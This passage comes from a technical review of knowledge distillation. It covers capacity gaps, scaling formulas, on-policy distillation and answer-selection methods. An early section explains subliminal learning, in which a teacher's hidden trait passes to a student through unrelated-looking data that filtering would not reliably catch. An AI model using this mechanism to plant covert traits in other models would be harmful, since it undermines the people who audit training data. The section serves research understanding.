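Distillation can also pass on habits unrelated to the task, and some are welcome. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students wrote less toxic text when trained on more ChatGPT answers, because the students also learned ChatGPT's way of declining requests.

Piskorz and colleagues tested an easily detected habit by telling a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to reason in Spanish. They also gave the teacher a correct worked solution to each science question, while the 1.5-billion-parameter student saw only the question. After training, each student answered 1,000 questions in science, medicine and mathematics, and GPT-5 judged whether the answers were mainly in Spanish.

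Every student switched to Spanish except the on-policy student trained with reverse KL, which mostly kept answering in English. Its text began in English, and a teacher given half a sentence in English will often finish it in English, whatever its instructions. Reverse KL lets the student settle on that continuation, while forward KL also penalises it for missing the Spanish ones. Students trained on the teacher's text practise on Spanish prefixes from the start. There was only one run per combination, so the result is promising but doesn't establish a way to keep out a teacher's style. It would also be a drawback if the student were meant to learn Spanish.

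*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes traits that pass from teacher to student through data with no visible connection to them, so someone reading the data would be unlikely to notice them. In one example, a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

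A short calculation suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

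$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input is about, so even a training step on a list of numbers tends to move the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different parameters, because their outputs no longer differ by $J\Delta$. It also covers only small changes, and a student could move slightly toward its teacher without visibly picking up the trait. But it explains why removing every mention of owls from the data would not reliably prevent the student from acquiring the trait.

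## Whether the teacher must be matched to the student

Ordinary distillation, like subliminal learning, can depend on how well the teacher and student match, and a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student. Adaptive teaching methods that choose questions based on a student's errors often change the answers too, so some of the benefit credited to the choice of questions may come from answers, or a teacher, that suit the student. On programming problems, for example, IOA gained more from adapting its explanations than from diagnosing errors.

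### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Two studies of image classifiers described the problem in 2019. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan trained a small network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet with different teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error, distilled throughout | Student's error, distillation stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.24% | |
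| ResNet-18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet-34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

When Cho and Hariharan used distillation throughout training, the student was less accurate than with ordinary training, whichever teacher they used. Distillation helped at first and hurt later, so they switched to the correct labels alone partway through. Distillation then did better than ordinary training, but the most accurate teacher still produced the least accurate student. The differences between teachers are small, though they saw a similar decline on CIFAR-10, where they repeated each run five times.

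They concluded that the student could not copy the larger teachers. On CIFAR-10, one student disagreed with a teacher three times its width on 6.3% of test images, and with a teacher eight times its width on 7.0%. When distillation ran throughout training, raising the temperature to 20 did not change the ranking of the teachers. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that large teachers are so confident that their soft targets contain little more than the label.

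If a student cannot reproduce a large teacher's solution, a less thoroughly trained teacher might be easier to copy. Cho and Hariharan stopped training a ResNet-50 teacher early, which raised the teacher's error from 23.85% to 27.01%. The student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, tried an intermediate model instead. A network with ten convolutional layers taught one with four, which then taught the two-layer student. This raised the student's accuracy from 72.6% to 73.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.35 points, and an eight-layer assistant did slightly worse than no assistant. These figures are the best test accuracies from 120 trials with different training settings, so some of the differences may be luck.

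Cho and Hariharan tested the same idea on CIFAR-10 and found no benefit. Their student had an average error of 8.03% when it learned directly from the large network and 7.99% when a medium-sized one came in between. The student did best, at 7.68%, with a simpler method, learning from a medium-sized teacher that had never learned from the large one, even though that teacher was less accurate than the medium-sized network in the chain.

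### A formula for the best teacher

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured the same effect in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the student's loss $L_S$, meaning its cross-entropy on ordinary text:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \Big(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

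Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

A better teacher has a lower $L_T$, which reduces the first term. But it also increases the second term, which measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, so improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Where it begins depends on the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde{L}_S$, which compares how well the teacher has learned with how well the student could learn alone. Larger students can therefore use stronger teachers.

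The formula does not include the teacher's size, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should produce equally good students if their losses are the same. This fits Cho and Hariharan's success with teachers whose training they stopped early. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size alone determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues treat that rule as a special case that holds when each teacher's training uses computation most efficiently for its size.

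They also prove that a capacity gap can arise in a much simpler model. Suppose a task consists of eight patterns, each with a true strength of 1, and the student can represent only the first two. The teacher can represent more patterns, but the squares of the strengths it gives them can add up to at most 2. Each error below is the sum of the squared differences from the true strengths.

| Patterns the teacher represents | Strength of each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
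|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The teacher improves by spreading its limited strength over more patterns. The student can represent only two of them, so it copies weaker versions of those two and gains nothing from the rest. This explanation depends on the limit staying the same as the teacher grows. If the largest teacher could give all eight patterns their full strength, the student's error would stay at 6.0. Larger networks usually have more total capacity, so the example shows one way a gap can arise, but not that real gaps arise this way.

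The formula also helps a developer decide whether to distill at all. With $F(N)$ for the computation a model of size $N$ needs to process one token, and $D_T$ for the number of tokens the teacher trained on, the total is about

$$3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T.$$

The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's training text, and training the teacher. If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training gives a better student for the same total computation. Distillation may still be worthwhile when the teacher has other uses or will teach many students.

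The compute needed to run a teacher also affects which one to use. When the teacher is already trained and only the compute for running it counts, the best choice is a relatively small teacher trained on a great deal of text.

All these results come from fixed-input distillation with soft targets on web text, and they concern average next-token loss. They do not establish how to choose a teacher for long reasoning or for training on the student's own answers.

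### A teacher with something new to teach

Li, Zuo and colleagues studied that case in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Several of their experiments used three related models. R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, are two of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. On competition problems, it scores far higher than R1-Distill-1.5B and slightly lower than R1-Distill-7B.

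| Student | Teacher | Result of on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell to about the same level |

The last two rows show the reverse-distillation experiment, in which the improved model learns from its own earlier version or from that version's larger relative. Learning from the earlier version made the student worse, as expected, because that teacher was weaker. The larger teacher, with 7 billion parameters, was slightly better than the student but reduced its performance just as much. Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers, both R1-Distill models, give nearly the same next-token probabilities on the student's text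 despite their different sizes. The student apparently learned the larger model's way of reasoning without gaining its extra ability.

They propose that, for distillation to succeed, the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher needs abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. To measure compatibility, they compared each model's 16 most probable tokens at each position. In a successful run, the share of tokens on both lists rose from about 72% to over 91%. Training only on the shared tokens worked nearly as well as training on all 16 of the student's most probable tokens.

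A possible confound weakens the main evidence that compatibility matters. In the main test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar accuracy. It learned more from the teacher made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model like the student. But that teacher had trained on the same collection of problems used as prompts for distillation. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that using prompts from the teacher's training collection improves distillation, so this overlap may account for some of the difference.

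The second condition is also hard to apply in advance. Li and colleagues used a teacher's training history to judge whether it had something new to offer, and did not measure this directly. The 7-billion-parameter teacher that failed did provide useful information. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random from the student's, it gave the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, versus 73% for the successful teacher. Yet it produced much smaller updates. The researchers suggest that its corrections at different tokens may partly cancel out, but have not tested this.

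A poor match can sometimes be repaired. When the Qwen student first trained on 200,000 answers from the less suitable teacher, later on-policy distillation worked much better. But the student that skipped this step had far less training overall, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from a better match.

A more surprising fix was to change the instructions in the prompt. Keeping the same mathematics problems but wording the instructions as in the training of the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, raised the student's accuracy on all three tests. The choice of inputs mattered here because they suited the teacher, not because they targeted the student's errors. Using the problems from a teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied.

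Even a well-matched teacher may be of little help near the end of a long answer. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from the student partway through long solutions. This raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000.

### Choosing among correct answers

When the student learns from written answers, a developer can keep the questions and change only the answers. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, had nine teachers answer the same mathematics questions and kept only the questions that all nine got right. Students trained on the most accurate teacher's answers were not consistently the best.

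Their method, SCAS, estimates how much each correct answer would change the student. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the score is

$$S(q,a) = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \|\mu_A\|^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A^\top \mu_Q).$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average loss on the tokens of the answer and the question. The vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are averages of the student's internal representations of those tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, $d_Q$ is 2, $\|\mu_A\|^2$ is 0.4 and $\mu_A^\top \mu_Q$ is 0.3, an answer with an average loss of 0.5 scores 0.20, and one with an average loss of 1.5 scores 0.90. The score is an estimate of the size of the gradient that takes little compute, and it ranked answers in much the same order as the true gradients did.

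SCAS sorts the correct answers to each question by this score and picks one at random from the lowest fifth. The student trains on the chosen answers, and SCAS then rescores all the answers with the updated student. This process runs for three rounds. Always taking the lowest-scoring answer worked less well.

The answers for mathematics came from 30 teachers, while those for following instructions all came from one model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table compares SCAS with the best of seven rival selection methods for Qwen2.5 students. IFEval and LiveBench are the two tests the students took after training on Llama's answers.

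| Student's parameters | Best rival, average of six tests | SCAS, average of six tests | Gain on IFEval | Gain on LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.0 | 24.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 billion | 49.1 | 52.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 56.8 | 60.3 | 5.9 | 1.2 |

SCAS gains a little over three points on average at every student size. The last two columns isolate the effect of choosing answers, because they use a single teacher. The gains in those columns are small, except for the largest student's gain on IFEval. Most of the larger gains are in mathematics, where choosing an answer also means choosing a teacher.

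GRACE, the best rival on average, also takes the student into account, so comparing it with SCAS understates the value of matching in general. Several other rivals did extremely badly. One selected correct answers by perplexity, which is higher when the student assigns a text a lower probability, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on them got only 20.6% on school arithmetic. The smallest student got 45.0% with SCAS. A difference that large suggests that some of the training answers damaged the larger student's existing abilities, or that it stopped giving answers the grader could read. All the students had already been trained to follow instructions, so SCAS may have done better partly because it did less damage to what they had already learned.

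SCAS and error-driven teaching can work together, although they seem to conflict because error-driven teaching looks for examples with large gradients. Even when a question is hard for the student, one correct answer can be much closer than another to what the student would write. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less when they learn a solution close to their existing behaviour, which is another reason to prefer the closer answer.

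### Leaving out what the student cannot learn

Some questions may have no answer that a small student can learn. Kag, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding a Student to Instill Knowledge*, reduce the influence of such examples during training. A small extra network, the guide, reads the teacher's internal features and predictions and gives each input $x$ a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. Leaving temperature aside, the distillation loss for one input becomes

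$$-\sum_y t_y \log\big(s_y + g(x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \in \text{top } K]\big),$$

where $t_y$ and $s_y$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $y$, and the bracket is 1 for the teacher's $K$ most likely classes and 0 for the rest. Say the teacher gives the correct class 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1. With $g(x) = 0.8$, the number inside the logarithm rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The pull on the student's probability for that class falls to a ninth of its original strength.

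Without a limit, the guide could excuse the student from everything. The method therefore sets a budget $\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{student is wrong on } x_i] \le \delta.$$

Training uses a smoother version of this rule and alternates between updating the guide and updating the student. After training, the student works without the guide.

Kag and colleagues illustrate the benefit with points on a line from 0 to 9. Points between 2 and 3 or between 5 and 7 are blue, and the rest are red. The student can mark only one interval as blue, so its best option is the longer one, which gives 87% accuracy. Ordinary distillation found this solution in 3 of 100 runs, because the shorter interval led the student to worse compromises. With the guide, which learned to discount the shorter interval, the student found the best solution in 90 of 100 runs.

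On real images, the method improved accuracy over ordinary distillation by up to 5% on CIFAR-100 and 2% on Tiny-ImageNet, a similar collection with 200 categories. The largest gains came when students were much smaller than their teachers.

The rule gives less weight to the kind of example that an error-driven method would pick. Which approach is right depends on whether the student can eventually learn the example, and a single wrong answer does not show that. Retesting after each round helps, because an example that the student still gets wrong after several rounds of good lessons is more likely to be beyond its ability.

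### Whether more training removes the mismatch

A sceptic could argue that these methods make up for poor training, and that a large enough student can learn from any strong teacher if it has good data and enough training time. A good deal of evidence from image classifiers supports this. Beyer and colleagues trained a student for a long time and brought it within a percentage point of a much larger teacher's accuracy. Stanton and colleagues found that a student could fail to match its teacher's predictions even when the two had the same architecture, so poor agreement does not prove that the student is too small. Poor training probably caused part of the capacity gap reported in 2019.

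Distilling for a long time seems to help less with language models, where ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation. Busbridge and colleagues do not know why their results differ from those of Beyer and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks, and differed in how much their training data was repeated.

A larger student reduces the gap too. In the scaling formula, the student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student's size and training data grow. But people usually distill a model because they need a small one, so using a larger student often defeats the purpose. Improving the data is more practical. With IOA, for example, better seed questions mattered far more than the choice of teaching method.

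None of this would have helped JustRL-1.5B when its teacher was its own earlier version. The two models are the same size, so the student already had enough capacity to copy its teacher. Further training could only have made the copy more exact, so the student needed a different target. Theoretical work on limited students suggests that a student can sometimes do well without closely copying its teacher, if it learns which actions succeed.

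### Separating questions, answers and teachers

The experiments so far cannot show which kind of matching matters most. Kessler and colleagues varied the questions, Hu and colleagues varied the answers and often the teacher with them, and Li and colleagues mainly varied the teacher. Their students, tasks and measures also differed. A direct comparison would start every run from the same student and combine these choices in all eight possible ways:

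| What varies | Without matching | Matched to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Random choice from a fixed pool | Those on which the student's loss on its own answers is highest |
| Answers | A random correct answer from the assigned teacher | A correct answer from the same teacher with a low SCAS score |
| Teacher | The most accurate one | The one that taught this student best in a small trial |

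Each run would use the same number of training tokens, and the researchers would also report the computation used for tests, trials and rejected answers. Each teacher would have to write several answers to every question, because if each wrote only one, choosing an answer would again mean choosing a teacher. The number of correct answers to choose from should also be equal, since selecting difficult questions would otherwise leave fewer of them. In Hu and colleagues' data, an average of 26.6 correct answers remained for each school arithmetic problem but only 16.9 for each problem in a harder collection.

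An extra set of runs could use questions that a different student got wrong, as Lu and Wang did with their primers. If those questions worked just as well, the benefit would come from their general difficulty rather than from a match with this student's errors. On-policy distillation would need its own runs that vary only the questions and the teacher, because the student writes the answers in that method.
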